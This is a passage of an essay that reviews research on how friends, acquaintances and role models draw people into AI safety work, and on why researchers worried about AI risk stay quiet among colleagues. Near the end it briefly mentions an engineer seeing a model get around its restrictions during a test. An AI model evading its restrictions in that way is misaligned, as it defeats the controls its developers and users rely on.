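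Lerner and Malmendier think the founders helped classmates recognise bad ideas. If the founders had instead made starting a business sound miserable, fewer of their classmates would probably have taken courses on entrepreneurship, but the number didn't change. It also made no difference whether the founders' earlier companies had done well. This evidence is indirect, since nobody recorded what the students said to one another.

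There are other reasons for caution. A moderate effect on success would be hard to detect, because the main analysis covers 60 sections and only 26 graduates in the data founded a successful business. The figures for new businesses come from a survey at graduation, when some students were only planning to start one. Students in sections with many founders also differed from the rest on six of 68 recorded traits, when three or four would be expected by chance; for instance, fewer had gone to Ivy League colleges. Lerner and Malmendier adjusted for several such differences.

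Earlier researchers found that people whose colleagues become entrepreneurs are more likely to do so themselves. Those people had chosen where to work, so selection could explain why the earlier results differ from Lerner and Malmendier's. Lerner and Malmendier point out that the difference could also arise because their students are more talented and better connected than most people who start a business.

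A friend in AI safety could easily talk someone out of a career move, as the founders seem to have done. Suppose Ruth had asked Amira about the job market before signing up for the evening course. Amira might have told her how hard it is to find work even after a fellowship, and Ruth might then have stayed in insurance.

It would be hard to tell whether Amira had done her a favour. A business that closes after a year has fairly clearly failed, but nobody can see what research a person would have done if she had gone into AI safety. The Harvard result shows that knowing insiders can lower the number of entrants, but not whether the people who stay out of AI safety are the ones who would have contributed least.

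### Role models, inventors and advisers

Two short talks had a much larger effect on students' majors than a year of living with a roommate. Porter and Serra, in *Gender Differences in the Choice of Major* (2020), ran an experiment at Southern Methodist University. Women made up nearly half of introductory economics classes there but only about a fifth of economics graduates. In spring 2016 they picked four of the ten introductory classes at random and sent in two women who had studied economics at the university and had successful careers. Each spoke for 15 minutes about her studies and her work.

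Porter and Serra compared the four classes with the six that had no visitors, and with the same classes a year earlier. The visits made women 8 percentage points more likely to major in economics, from a base of 9%. They also doubled the share of women who took an intermediate economics course the next year, from 11% to 22%. Men's choices didn't change. Most of the women who switched would otherwise have studied humanities, and those who went on to intermediate economics did as well in the exam as women from the other classes.

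The visitors gave the students new information about jobs, but Porter and Serra conclude that this information didn't cause the change. They suggest that the women inspired the students. The women visited only four classes at one university, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. The choice of speakers may matter too. Two female economics students interviewed a shortlist of graduates, including men, and picked the two they found most impressive.

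This probably explains much of the difference from Dartmouth. A roommate who happens to study economics has no reason to promote it, whereas these two visitors came to talk about what it had done for them. Someone who works in AI safety and wants her friends to join her is more like the visitors. But choosing a major in your first or second year is a smaller commitment than leaving a job, and the visitors didn't have to address worries about paying rent. Their success is stronger evidence that meeting someone in a field can lead people to consider the field than that it can lead them to enter it.

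The best-known evidence on a rarer career concerns inventors. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2019) linked patent records to tax records and found that children who grew up around inventors were more likely to become inventors. Parents choose where to live, and places with many inventors probably also have good schools and plenty of money. But good schools alone would hardly explain why the children tended to invent the same kinds of things as the adults around them. Among adults in Boston, for instance, those who had grown up in Silicon Valley were especially likely to hold computer patents, while those from Minneapolis, which has many medical device makers, were especially likely to hold medical device patents.

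The influence also depended on sex. Girls were more likely to invent in a particular field if women in their area did so, but the number of men inventing in that field had no such effect. Similarly, female speakers in the Dallas experiment changed only women's choices. This pattern may help explain why women in effective altruism are more likely than men to have heard of it through a personal contact, though the survey figures can't confirm this.

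Few children have grown up near anyone who works on AI safety, so childhood exposure can't explain much of today's field. The results about inventors are useful mainly because they show that contact can affect entry even into an occupation that very few people choose. But they reflect the effect of living in a place for years, so they don't show how much a single friend can affect someone's career choice.

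Adults choose their contacts, but rarely for every trait those contacts have. A young biomedical scientist, for example, picks an adviser largely for the research topic and location, and may pay little attention to whether the adviser patents discoveries. *Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching* (Azoulay, Liu and Stuart, 2017) adjusted for the traits scientists do consider when choosing an adviser, and found that those who had trained under advisers with patents were more likely to patent their own work later.

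Their conclusion depends on having adjusted for everything that mattered. If some scientists sought out advisers with commercial interests in ways the data didn't capture, part of the advisers' apparent influence would be selection. But the situation is familiar in AI safety, where a student may join a professor's group to work on machine learning and only later discover that the professor worries about AI risk. Advisers also have more power over a career than friends do, because they suggest projects and write references.

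### Whether to go, and where

Once people had chosen an activity, peers had particularly large effects on where, and with whom, they did it. When both students in a two-person Dartmouth room joined a fraternity or sorority, they joined the same one 27% of the time, compared with about 5% by chance. When Harvard students could pick business-plan partners from their whole year, 33% of pairs were from the same section, compared with about 10% by chance. *Beyond the “Old Boys’ Network”* (Zhu, 2022) found that community college students were more likely to end up at the firm of someone from their own class than at the firm of someone who took the same course in a different class.

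So a friend may influence which AI safety organisation someone joins more than whether they enter the field. Max's introductions to the retreat, the course and the internship seem to fit this pattern, since he already wanted to do the work. But moving from one fraternity to another takes almost no effort, whereas some people in AI safety would otherwise be in completely different jobs (Ruth would be testing insurance software).

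### A study of AI safety entrants

Nobody appears to have run a study of this kind on AI safety. One reason is that so few people enter the field. Suppose one student in 1,000 enters, and having a friend in the field doubles the chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting this effect at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 23,500 students with such a friend and as many without. Even decades of random housing assignments at one university would not provide enough students.

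Starting with people who are closer to entering the field would be easier. Before sending out decisions, a fellowship such as MATS could ask each applicant to name five close friends outside the field, then ask those friends how worried they are about AI and what work they are considering. Over the next few years, researchers could compare how many friends of applicants who just got in enter the field with how many friends of those who just missed out do. Getting in is partly luck for applicants near the cut-off, so the two groups of friends should be much alike at the start, and a later difference would probably be due to the applicant's success.

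If 2% of one group entered and 4% of the other, the researchers would need about 1,140 friends in each group, or the friends of roughly 230 applicants. They would need more in practice, because one person's friends tend to resemble one another and some would not reply. Several fellowships would probably have to pool their applicants.

This would measure the effect of a friend getting into the field. It would miss much of Dan's early influence on Ruth, because friends of rejected applicants have also heard about AI risk from them. Some rejected applicants would also enter the field another way, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

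Studying doctoral advisers could help with the earlier steps. Some machine learning professors took up safety research when they already had doctoral students, so those students can't have chosen them for it. Researchers could compare these students with others in the same department whose advisers never took up safety research. A department-wide interest in AI risk would affect both groups, so it couldn't explain a difference between them.

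Course organisers could run the easiest version of this experiment. They already divide students into discussion groups, and could place someone who works in the field in half of those groups at random. They would have to follow up with everyone who started the course, including those who dropped out, and ask them all the same questions. Otherwise they would miss people who stayed in their current careers because they heard an honest account of the job market.

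## Which kinds of relationship draw people into a cause or a job?

Dan is an old friend of Ruth's, whereas a researcher placed in her discussion group by course organisers would be a stranger. Research on recruitment supports two answers about which of them should matter more. Sociologists who study religions and political movements find that people tend to join alongside friends and relatives. Those who study jobs find that people often get them through acquaintances they seldom see. AI safety is both a cause and a labour market, so each answer may be right about part of it.

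### Miss Lee and her neighbours

In 1962 the sociologists Lofland and Stark began attending the meetings of a small religious group on the American West Coast. Its members followed a Korean prophet and expected God to restore the Garden of Eden by 1967. In *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965), Lofland and Stark tried to explain why people joined. The group's missionary, whom they call Miss Lee, first spoke at public events but won no converts that way, according to Everton (2013) in *Why Do Some Churches (and Synagogues, Temples, Mosques) Grow?* Her first five converts were a housewife called Bertha, two of Bertha's neighbours, the husband of one neighbour, and his workmate.

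Lofland and Stark concluded that conversion required seven conditions. The convert had to be under strain, look to religion for answers and be searching for a new faith. She had to meet the group at a turning point in her life, such as a move to a strange town or a failed exam. Then she had to grow attached to a member, have no outside attachment strong enough to hold her back, and finally see members daily.

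People often grew attached to members of the group before they believed its message. Miss Lee, by her own account, had lived in the prophet's household while she still disagreed with him intellectually. Lofland and Stark describe the last stage of conversion as "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". Ties to people outside the group drew people away from it. A newly married student had begun to believe, but the meetings embarrassed his wife. One night he announced in tears that he was leaving, though he still thought the message was probably true, and he took months to stop believing it.

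Daily contact seems to have turned agreement into action. The five early converts said they had believed for many months before they gave the group their time and money. They began giving these only after Miss Lee moved in with one of the couples, near the others' homes.

This evidence comes from 21 converts, with full information on 15. All of them fit the model, which is unsurprising because Lofland and Stark built it from the same people. Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, called it the most refined and widely cited account of conversion in sociology. But Breschel notes in an encyclopedia entry that Lofland himself maintained that it showed how one might model conversion to a particular movement and was not meant for wider use.

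### Ten thousand doors or twenty living rooms

Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge's *Networks of Faith* (1980) draws on records for every Mormon missionary in Washington state in 1976–77, which covered failures as well as successes. When missionaries knocked on strangers' doors, 0.1% of contacts ended in a conversion. The rate was 7% or 8% when a church member had given them the person's name, and close to 50% when a member invited a friend or relative home to meet them.

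Some of that difference must be due to selection. Mormons choose whom to invite, and a person who agrees to spend an evening with missionaries at a friend's home is already more receptive than someone who answers the doorbell. The friend may have made them receptive over months or simply noticed that they were. The church evidently believed friendship could make people receptive, because an article in its official magazine advised members to build close ties with non-Mormons before bringing up religion.

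A method with a high success rate also doesn't necessarily produce most of the converts. At these rates, missionaries would gain about ten converts from knocking on 10,000 doors and about ten from holding 20 meetings in living rooms. The meetings would take far less of the missionaries' time, but members would need to have 20 friends willing to come.

In the same year, David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson compared how a range of movements recruited their members. In all but one, relatives, friends and acquaintances had brought in more than half of the members, and in several, over 90%. The exception was the Hare Krishnas, who required members to cut ties with outsiders. Members therefore had no outside friends to recruit and had to approach strangers in public places.

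Everton writes in *Networks and Religion* that recruitment through social ties comes as close to a law as anything in the social sciences. Walgrave and Wouters (2014) report in *The Missing Link in the Diffusion of Protest* that protest researchers had also come to agree on the idea. But much of the evidence consists of the percentage of members who joined through someone they knew. In the 1990s, about 85% of Presbyterians said they had joined their congregation because they already knew someone in it. Like surveys of AI safety entrants, that figure leaves out people who know a member but never join.

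China's illegal house churches may be an exception. Some researchers report that they recruit many members from outside their existing networks, though others found that 90% of rural Chinese Christians first encountered Christianity through someone they knew. In *Sects & Stats*, Lewis (2014) found that, across a variety of new religions, personal networks were not always the main point of first contact. He also found that the main route changes as a movement develops, which researchers often miss because they study each group at a single point in time. Effective altruism has changed in a similar way, and LessWrong now introduces a much smaller share of its members than it did in 2014.

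### The applicants who stayed at home

Freedom Summer provides a better comparison group. In 1964 civil rights organisations asked students from across the United States, most of them white, to spend the summer in Mississippi registering Black voters and teaching. The work was dangerous, and in June, as the first volunteers were arriving, Ku Klux Klan members murdered three civil rights workers.

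For *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986), the sociologist Doug McAdam found the original application forms for Freedom Summer and compared 720 people who went with 241 who applied but withdrew. Since all of them had volunteered, he could study why some people act on a conviction and others with much the same conviction do not. The forms asked applicants to name people who should hear about their summer, so McAdam could see which applicants knew other volunteers or activists.

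Those who went had more and closer ties to other participants, belonged to more organisations and had done more civil rights work before. *Activism and social linkages* (2017) reports that they were not appreciably more committed to the project than those who stayed at home. It attributes the difference in who went to social position, since participants' ties left them better placed to act on a commitment that both groups shared.

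Applicants filled in the forms before they knew whether they would go, so those who went can't have added friends to their lists in hindsight. Almost none of the evidence on how people enter AI safety was recorded in advance like this. Selection is still possible, because the friendships weren't assigned at random. For example, two room-mates who applied together may both have been keener than their forms showed.

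McAdam returned to the same applicants with Ronnelle Paulsen in *Specifying the Relationship Between Social Ties and Activism* (1993). They pointed out that everyone belongs to several circles, and that some may oppose what others encourage. A student might have had a close friend going to Mississippi and parents begging her not to go. Once McAdam and Paulsen took more of this into account, a strong tie to another volunteer no longer predicted who went. The people most likely to go identified strongly with some role and had ties that reinforced it. On this account, a student who thought of herself above all as a Christian, and whose church friends believed that Christians ought to go, was more likely to go than one who merely knew another volunteer. McAdam and Paulsen relied partly on questionnaires that applicants had answered some twenty years later, so hindsight is a problem for this result.

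Ziad Munson went further in questioning whether belief comes before involvement. For *The Making of Pro-life Activists* (2008), he interviewed more than a hundred people in four American cities, including some who opposed abortion but took no part in the movement. Around a quarter of the activists told him they had supported abortion rights when they first got involved, and others had held no settled view. Typically, a friend or fellow churchgoer had invited them to an event when their lives were changing, and their convictions hardened as they took part.

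Activists may exaggerate how much their views have changed. Lofland and Stark noticed that converts liked to describe how terrible life had been before and how wonderful it was now. But a movement's members have little reason to falsely claim that they once opposed it, and Munson's non-activists show that holding the belief isn't enough to make someone an activist. If Dan had asked Ruth to keep him company at an evening course before she took AI risk seriously, she might have become worried in week four. She would then have reached the fourth of the five steps before the second.

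### Nine close contacts out of fifty-four

Mark Granovetter asked professional, technical and managerial workers in a Boston suburb how they had found their latest jobs. Many had heard of the job through someone they knew. *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973) reports how often 54 of these people had been seeing that contact at the time: nine at least twice a week, 30 occasionally, and 15 once a year or less. Some of the contacts were old colleagues or college friends whom the job changer had barely kept up with.

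Granovetter explained this by noting that a person's close friends have probably met one another, so the whole group hears much the same news. An acquaintance moves among people outside that group and hears of vacancies its members don't. A close friend is usually more eager to help but has less new information to offer. The useful information also tended to pass through few people. In 84% of cases it came directly from the employer or through one go-between.

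Granovetter's counts of nine, 30 and 15 don't account for people having far more acquaintances than close friends. Suppose that each of the 54 people saw ten contacts at least twice a week and knew 200 others less well. Nine jobs came through the close contacts and 45 through the others, so any single close contact would have been four times as likely to lead to a job. The figures suggest that acquaintances together are a large source of job news, but they can't show how gaining one more acquaintance compares with gaining one more friend.

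*A Causal Test of the Strength of Weak Ties* (Rajkumar et al., 2022) analyzes experiments that LinkedIn ran over five years on "People You May Know", the feature that suggests new connections. The experiments covered more than 20 million people, 2 billion new connections and 600,000 new jobs. LinkedIn tested several versions of the feature's algorithm, some of which produced more weak ties than others. It assigned members to versions at random, so selection can't explain the results.

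Weaker ties generally did more to help people change jobs. Moderately weak ties were the most useful when tie strength was measured by how many contacts two people had in common, ahead of both close ties and ties between people who shared almost no contacts. The weakest ties were the most useful when strength was measured by how often two people interacted. Weak ties helped more than strong ties in industries that rely heavily on digital technology, but less in other industries.

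AI safety looks more like the digital industries, so acquaintances probably matter for hiring there too. Measured by mutual contacts, Ruth's tie to Amira was weaker than ideal, because they shared only Dan. A fellow who has spent three months in an office with other trainees would share several contacts with a possible employer. However, the experiments mostly involved ordinary job changes, so they don't show that a new LinkedIn connection could persuade someone outside the field to worry about existential risk from AI.

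### One messenger, several supporters

The two lines of research are compatible if news of a job spreads differently from willingness to change careers. Ruth needs to hear of a vacancy only once. But leaving a steady job for an unfamiliar field is risky and may look odd, and one person's example may not be enough to persuade her, because that person could be eccentric. If several people she respects make the same choice, she has more reason to think it sensible, more people to ask about it and less fear of looking foolish. Granovetter's later threshold model, in which each person acts once enough others have acted, rests on a similar idea.

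Different networks are useful when people join only after several others they know have done so. Suppose Ruth will take an evening course only if two people she knows are taking it. If Dan, whom she knows, signs up with five friends she has never met, she still knows only one person on the course. If one of the five is also her friend, she knows two and will join. Acquaintances in distant circles are good at spreading news because they share so few friends, but for the same reason they rarely lead to a second or third person she knows joining.

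Damon Centola tested this in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (2010). He recruited 1,528 people through health websites, gave each an anonymous profile and matched them with several "health buddies". He placed them at random in one of two kinds of network. In one, a person's buddies tended to be buddies with each other. In the other, people had the same number of buddies, but their links were scattered across the network, so buddies rarely had buddies in common. He then invited one person in each network to join a health forum. Whenever someone joined, their buddies got an email about it.

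About 54% of people in the clustered networks joined the forum, compared with 38% in the scattered ones, and joining spread about four times as fast. If joining spread like news, it should have spread further and faster through the scattered links. People who received a second email were more likely to join than those who received only one.

Random placement rules out selection here too, and the experiment also separates how close people's contacts are from how many they have. The two usually go together because old friends tend to share other friends, so a person with one close friend in a movement often has several contacts in it. Centola's buddies were anonymous strangers, so closeness can't have produced the effect. Several weak ties to people doing the same thing can apparently have some of the influence that people credit to strong ties.

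But joining a health forum is free and takes a few minutes. People may well have a greater need for support from several others when a choice is more demanding, as the theory predicts, but Centola didn't vary how demanding the choice was. He also didn't test whether one trusted friend could outweigh three strangers, which is roughly the choice between Dan and a reading group.

### Matching the ties to the steps

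No one has run any of these studies on people entering AI safety, so applying them to the five steps is inference. The examples from the field come from the memories of people who stayed in it.

Hearing of AI risk should need only one messenger, who could be an acquaintance, a podcast or a stranger on a forum. Getting a job should also depend heavily on news and introductions from people outside a person's close circle. Neel Nanda's careers call and Max's series of introductions both fit this. (An applicant without such acquaintances may never hear of the opening.)

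The middle steps look more like Freedom Summer. Taking AI risk seriously costs little money, but it can mean holding a view that one's friends find strange, and changing career can mean giving up a salary and several years of experience. If the theory of repeated support is right, Dan's influence alone may not be enough at these steps. Ruth could attribute his worry to a taste for unpopular arguments, but that would be harder if a former manager whose judgement she trusts shared the worry.

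Ruth should be careful about how much weight she gives the second endorsement, though. If Dan and the manager both got their views from the same essay, both endorsements rest on the same argument. Agreement among friends can make a choice feel safer without adding support for the belief behind it. Someone deciding whether AI risk is real would do well to ask how each friend came to the view.

Reading groups may be effective at training because they bring several supporters together every week. Members of such a group, like Adam's at Harvard, often know one another, as people do in Centola's clustered networks. A course that pairs each student with one distant mentor would offer less contact with a connected group of supporters, even if the mentor knew far more.

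Close ties may also help people stay. Stark and Bainbridge studied a group that was certain the world would soon end. Of the members directly related to its leaders, 14% left, compared with 25% of those related only to the leaders' relatives, such as in-laws, and two-thirds of those with no relatives in the group. Leaving was harder for someone whose whole family would stay behind, but the leaders' relatives may also have believed more firmly. The figures suggest that a new entrant to AI safety with no friends in the field is more likely to leave, though they can't be used to predict how many will, since a researcher can change jobs without losing her family.

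Someone whose friends all work in AI safety has strong support for staying in the field but no friends outside it to recruit. The Hare Krishnas took this trade-off to an extreme. Ruth, who has years of colleagues in insurance, can probably reach more people who have never considered AI safety than a researcher who lives and socialises with other researchers.

### Mississippi and a research salary

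A safety researcher could fairly object to this comparison. Freedom Summer volunteers risked their lives, and Miss Lee's followers handed over their wages and lived together in shared houses. But an interpretability researcher at a large AI company gets a good salary, and her former classmates may envy her. She doesn't need to be converted to a cause if the pay and the interesting problems are enough to make her take the job.

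Another difference is that safety organisations turn away most applicants, whereas Miss Lee and most movements would take anyone. Someone who wants to work in AI safety but doesn't may simply have had no offer, whereas a willing volunteer who stays at home has usually chosen to. Movement research was designed to explain why people join, and explains little about how employers choose whom to hire. Movement researchers have also done little work on people whose cause is part of their profession. *Differential Participation in Professional Activism* (2014), a study of lawyers who represented detainees at Guantánamo Bay, says that scholars tend to treat professionals as all alike and their activism as secondary.

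The comparison with religion can also be unfair to the ideas. A belief adopted through friends can still be true, and many claims about AI can be checked, unlike a prophecy about unseen spirits. An engineer who watches a model get around its restrictions during a test has a reason to worry that doesn't depend on her friends.

The LinkedIn experiments are therefore a better guide than Freedom Summer to the case of an engineer who moves to the safety team at her own company on the same pay. But many entrants' situations fall between the two. Ruth, for example, gives up a steady job for a course with no guaranteed post at the end, and has to explain this to her parents. Joining the field in 2010 was odder still. The pattern doesn't depend on danger or religion. The March of Dimes, a respectable American health charity, was one of the organisations Snow, Zurcher and Ekland-Olson compared, and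 most of its volunteers had also come in through people they knew.

The findings about people outside a movement may apply best to AI safety, because they don't depend on danger or strange doctrines. The student who left Miss Lee's group still thought its message was probably true, but his wife disliked it. Ruth's ties outside AI safety are mostly with colleagues, and after that lunch she doesn't know what any of them would say if she told them she was worried.

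## Why do people who worry about AI risk stay silent among colleagues?

Ruth laughed along with her manager's joke about robots, so nobody at the table learned that the article had bothered her. In 2022, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute similarly argued that news about AI risk spread slowly among machine learning researchers because those who changed their minds usually didn't tell their peers.

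Bensinger thought people who worried about AI risk were partly afraid of sounding like weird outsiders, because artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people, was associated with films. Colleagues might also hear a warning as an attack on the field. Scientists had no accepted way to discuss steering a technology over decades, or not doing some research because of where it might lead. Biologists did something like this at Asilomar in 1975, when they agreed limits on genetic engineering, but Bensinger pointed out that people cite Asilomar so often because it was so unusual.

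Researchers also had reason to talk AI up to make their work sound important and to play it down to sound serious. Bensinger thought many avoided this conflict by changing the subject, for instance by arguing about whether "AGI" was the right word or talking about curing cancer without saying how AI would do it.

He thought the subject would become normal if enough people said bluntly what they really thought, including the parts that sound strange. He believed that an offhand remark by Elon Musk in 2014 had done more to get people talking than a careful essay by Stephen Hawking, because readers could tell from Hawking's tone that people had to watch their words on the subject.

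All this is the impression of one insider, Bensinger, who wanted the field to worry more and had no count of the researchers who had privately changed their minds. A few candid people could set off a rapid change if there were many such researchers, but otherwise they would mostly discover that their colleagues disagreed with them.

### What a quiet lunch table can hide

Suppose six of the eight people on Ruth's team are privately worried about AI, but each of the six thinks that most of the others aren't. This is pluralistic ignorance, which occurs when most members of a group hold a view and wrongly believe that most of the others do not.

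In 1993 the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller reported four studies of this mistake among college students. Students believed they were more uncomfortable with drinking habits on campus than the average student. In one study, which followed students over a semester, the men's attitudes moved towards what they wrongly took to be the norm, while the women's did not. If misjudging colleagues' views has the same effect on worry about AI risk, some researchers who keep quiet in their first year in a lab will have stopped worrying by the second, and will then sincerely say in surveys that they are not concerned.

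In 1974 the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described another way a view can disappear from conversation, which she called the spiral of silence. She argued that people watch which opinions are gaining ground, and that those who think theirs is losing tend to go quiet for fear of being isolated. The opinion then looks even less popular, so more of its holders go quiet. This can happen even to people who know they are in a minority. If only three of the eight people in Ruth's team are worried, and two of them stop mentioning it after the manager's joke, the third may conclude that she is the only one left.

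Ruth went beyond staying quiet and laughed. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means misrepresenting what one wants or thinks because of social pressure. People can do it even when they know what the others really think. Everyone at a dictator's rally may know that everyone else hates him too, and still clap because the police are watching.

Macy and Evtushenko note in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (2020) that scholars have used all of these ideas to explain why the Iranian revolution and the collapse of the Soviet Union came as such a surprise. The ideas overlap, but they suggest different remedies. If Ruth's colleagues are wrong about one another, an anonymous poll of the team might be enough to get them talking. If the worried employees really are a minority, the same poll would only confirm it. A poll also wouldn't help an employee whose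 manager does think less of people who talk about extinction.

### Smoke in the waiting room

People can fail to act on a possible danger because everyone around them looks calm. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Latané and Darley had students complete questionnaires in a room that began to fill with smoke. When students were alone, 75% reported the smoke. Only 10% did when they sat with two actors who, according to a psychology textbook from Macmillan, looked up briefly at the smoke and went back to their questionnaires.

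The experiment also included eight groups of three real participants. If each person had been as likely to report the smoke as someone who was alone, at least one person would have reported it in about 98% of groups. But in five of the eight groups nobody reported it, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough.

Yudkowsky used this experiment in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) to explain why AI researchers weren't acting on AI risk. In his account, each person in the room tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting, sees calm faces and stays. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false, but people leave when it rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks silly for leaving. Yudkowsky argued that there would never be such an alarm for AI, because any sign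 of danger would be open to dispute.

Yudkowsky also described a conference panel on which most of the famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, while two stayed quiet. He was in the audience and asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two people gave tentative answers. He concluded that the panellists had expressed confidence earlier to please the audience, not because they had worked out a forecast. He may be right, but nobody watching could tell whether the two quiet panellists disagreed with the others or had nothing to add.

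Katja Grace (2021), who has surveyed AI experts about the future, points out that Latané and Darley preferred a slightly different explanation of their own experiment. They thought that people who see others looking relaxed may not interpret the smoke as dangerous at all. Applied to AI, Yudkowsky's version describes a researcher who is worried but too embarrassed to say so. In Latané and Darley's, she has seen that nobody in her department is alarmed and concluded that there is nothing to be alarmed about. Blunt candour from a colleague could help in either case, but only the first researcher already has a worry she could voice in response.

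Grace also doubts that fire alarms work as Yudkowsky says. She describes a filmed rerun of the experiment in which people surrounded by actors stayed in the room even though smoke was coming in and an alarm was ringing. She expects embarrassment to slow people down but not stop them. As evidence builds up, a few people speak early despite looking foolish, which makes it easier for the next few. A summary of her essay, *Beyond fire alarms*, lists climate change, the ozone hole and nuclear weapons as risks that people came to worry about openly, though there was no single moment when this became acceptable.

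### A hundred colleagues

How many people follow a few early speakers depends on how many others each person waits for before speaking. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) calls this number the person's threshold. Its main example is a riot, but the model fits any choice between two actions whose downsides depend on how many other people choose them, including whether to admit to colleagues that one is worried about AI.

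In a hypothetical department of 100 researchers who are all privately worried, one will speak up even if nobody else has, so her threshold is 0. Another will speak once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to a threshold of 99. After the first researcher speaks, the one with threshold 1 does too, then the one with threshold 2, until all 100 have spoken.

If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the same researcher still speaks first, but nobody else will speak after only one example. The two people with a threshold of 2 stay silent, and so does everyone with a higher threshold. The department ends up with one outspoken researcher and 99 silent ones, although the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

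Let F(x) be the number of people whose threshold is x or lower. If r people have spoken by today, F(r) will have spoken by tomorrow, and nothing changes once F(r) = r. In the original department, F(0) = 1, F(1) = 2, F(2) = 3 and so on up to F(99) = 100. After the change, F(0) is still 1, but F(1) is also 1, so the process stops after one person has spoken.

A visitor would probably think that the altered department had one crank and 99 sensible people. Granovetter warned against this mistake of inferring individuals' attitudes from the group's behavior. He also expected people with less secure jobs to have higher thresholds, and gave the example of teachers without tenure deciding whether to strike. A doctoral student who needs a reference from her supervisor is in much the same position.

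Macy and Evtushenko give an even starker example, in which 100 people would each act if just one other person went first. Nobody ever acts, even though all of them are very nearly ready to.

Real people don't follow their thresholds exactly, so Macy and Evtushenko replaced the strict rule with a probability. A person with threshold T acts with probability 1/(1 + e^(m(T − L))), where L is the percentage of the group already acting and m measures how strictly people keep to their thresholds. With m set at 0.2, a researcher with a threshold of 2 who has heard one colleague speak still has a 45% chance of speaking at the next step. Of the 100 people who were each waiting for somebody else, about 45 would speak at the first step. A single gap in the thresholds therefore rarely keeps people silent for long.

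Under the same formula, a researcher with a high threshold, who wants half the department to speak first, has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of speaking when nobody else has. So if a whole field stays quiet for years, the lack of one slightly braver person is unlikely to be the reason. Either most worried people would speak only after many others had, or few people were worried. We can't tell which from Granovetter's model, because it takes the thresholds as given. It also assumes that everyone can see what everyone else is doing, whereas a researcher mostly sees her own lab.

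### What researchers think their colleagues think

People can badly misjudge other people's opinions. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) surveyed a representative sample of 6,119 Americans for *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*. Between 66% and 80% supported major climate policies, but 80% to 90% underestimated how common this support and concern about climate change were. One of the researchers told Scientific American, in *Climate Change Actions Are Far More Popular Than People in U.S. Realize*, that about 80% of Americans favoured building renewable energy projects on public land, but they thought the figure was 43%.

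Those people were guessing about strangers across a whole country. AI researchers might guess more accurately about their colleagues, because they know some of them, read their papers and meet them at conferences.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) tested this in a survey of researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Respondents gave their own views on a list of controversial statements and guessed what percentage of their colleagues would agree with each one. The results cover 327 people who had published at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years.

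Of those who took a side, 58% agreed that understanding AGI, including its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for the field. Their guesses about one another's views split in a similar way, so they knew the subject divided them. This counts against the simplest account of pluralistic ignorance, in which most researchers take AGI seriously but each thinks hardly anyone else does.

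The same people were far off when they guessed their colleagues' views on other subjects. They guessed that 47% would agree that scaled-up versions of existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. Two-thirds thought that most published work in the field was of dubious scientific value, about 19 points more than they had guessed. Michael and colleagues suggest that people critical of the field's standards may be less likely to say so in public. Respondents who were completely confident in their guesses had the largest average error, although the differences were small.

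The AGI result is also consistent with fear as a reason for silence. Researchers can think that AGI deserves attention without thinking that it could kill people. In Michael and colleagues' survey, 36% of respondents found it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and some of the others said they would have agreed with a milder wording. A worried researcher could therefore have been right to think she was in a minority, which fits Noelle-Neumann's account better than Prentice and Miller's. Even a researcher who knows that half her colleagues agree with her may keep quiet if the person who decides on her promotion does not.

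Only about 5% of eligible researchers responded, and more than half of the respondents worked in the United States. They answered in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT came out. No one seems to have surveyed AI researchers since then on both how worried they are about AI risk and how worried they think their colleagues are. Anyone who does should also ask whether respondents have ever mentioned the subject at work, and what happened when they did. Comparing the two levels of worry would show whether researchers misjudge their colleagues, but the extra questions are needed to find out whether misjudging them keeps people quiet.

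### Perhaps most of them aren't worried

A lab can also be quiet about AI risk because its members have other concerns. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Only 3.4% of the 3,718 answers the team sorted mentioned existential risk, according to Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. Another 4.0% mentioned alignment and control, which concern whether AI systems will do what people want. The most common answer was malicious use (10.6%), and more people named hype (5.1%) than existential risk. Respondents were writing to a research team, not speaking in front of their department, so embarrassment probably explains little of why so few mentioned existential risk.

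But the question was about people's greatest worry. Ruth might think AI could kill everyone and still write "jobs", because she expects to lose hers first.

In a differently worded 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can honestly say that misinformation worries her more. She may not feel that she is hiding anything, although many people would be alarmed to hear her estimate.

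In the same paper, people who came to a public event at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before it began. They had chosen to attend, and their question was worded slightly differently. Still, someone who regularly socializes with people like these could easily overestimate how many of her colleagues are secretly worried. Bensinger, who worked at an institute devoted to AI risk, may have made the same error.

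Others may stay silent because they have no settled view. Yudkowsky cites a survey that asked 352 researchers when AI would be able to take over human work. Those asked about every occupation gave it an even chance within 121 years, while a randomly chosen group asked about every task gave it an even chance within 44 years. Since a small change of wording moved the answer by 77 years, many respondents probably hadn't thought much about the question before the survey.

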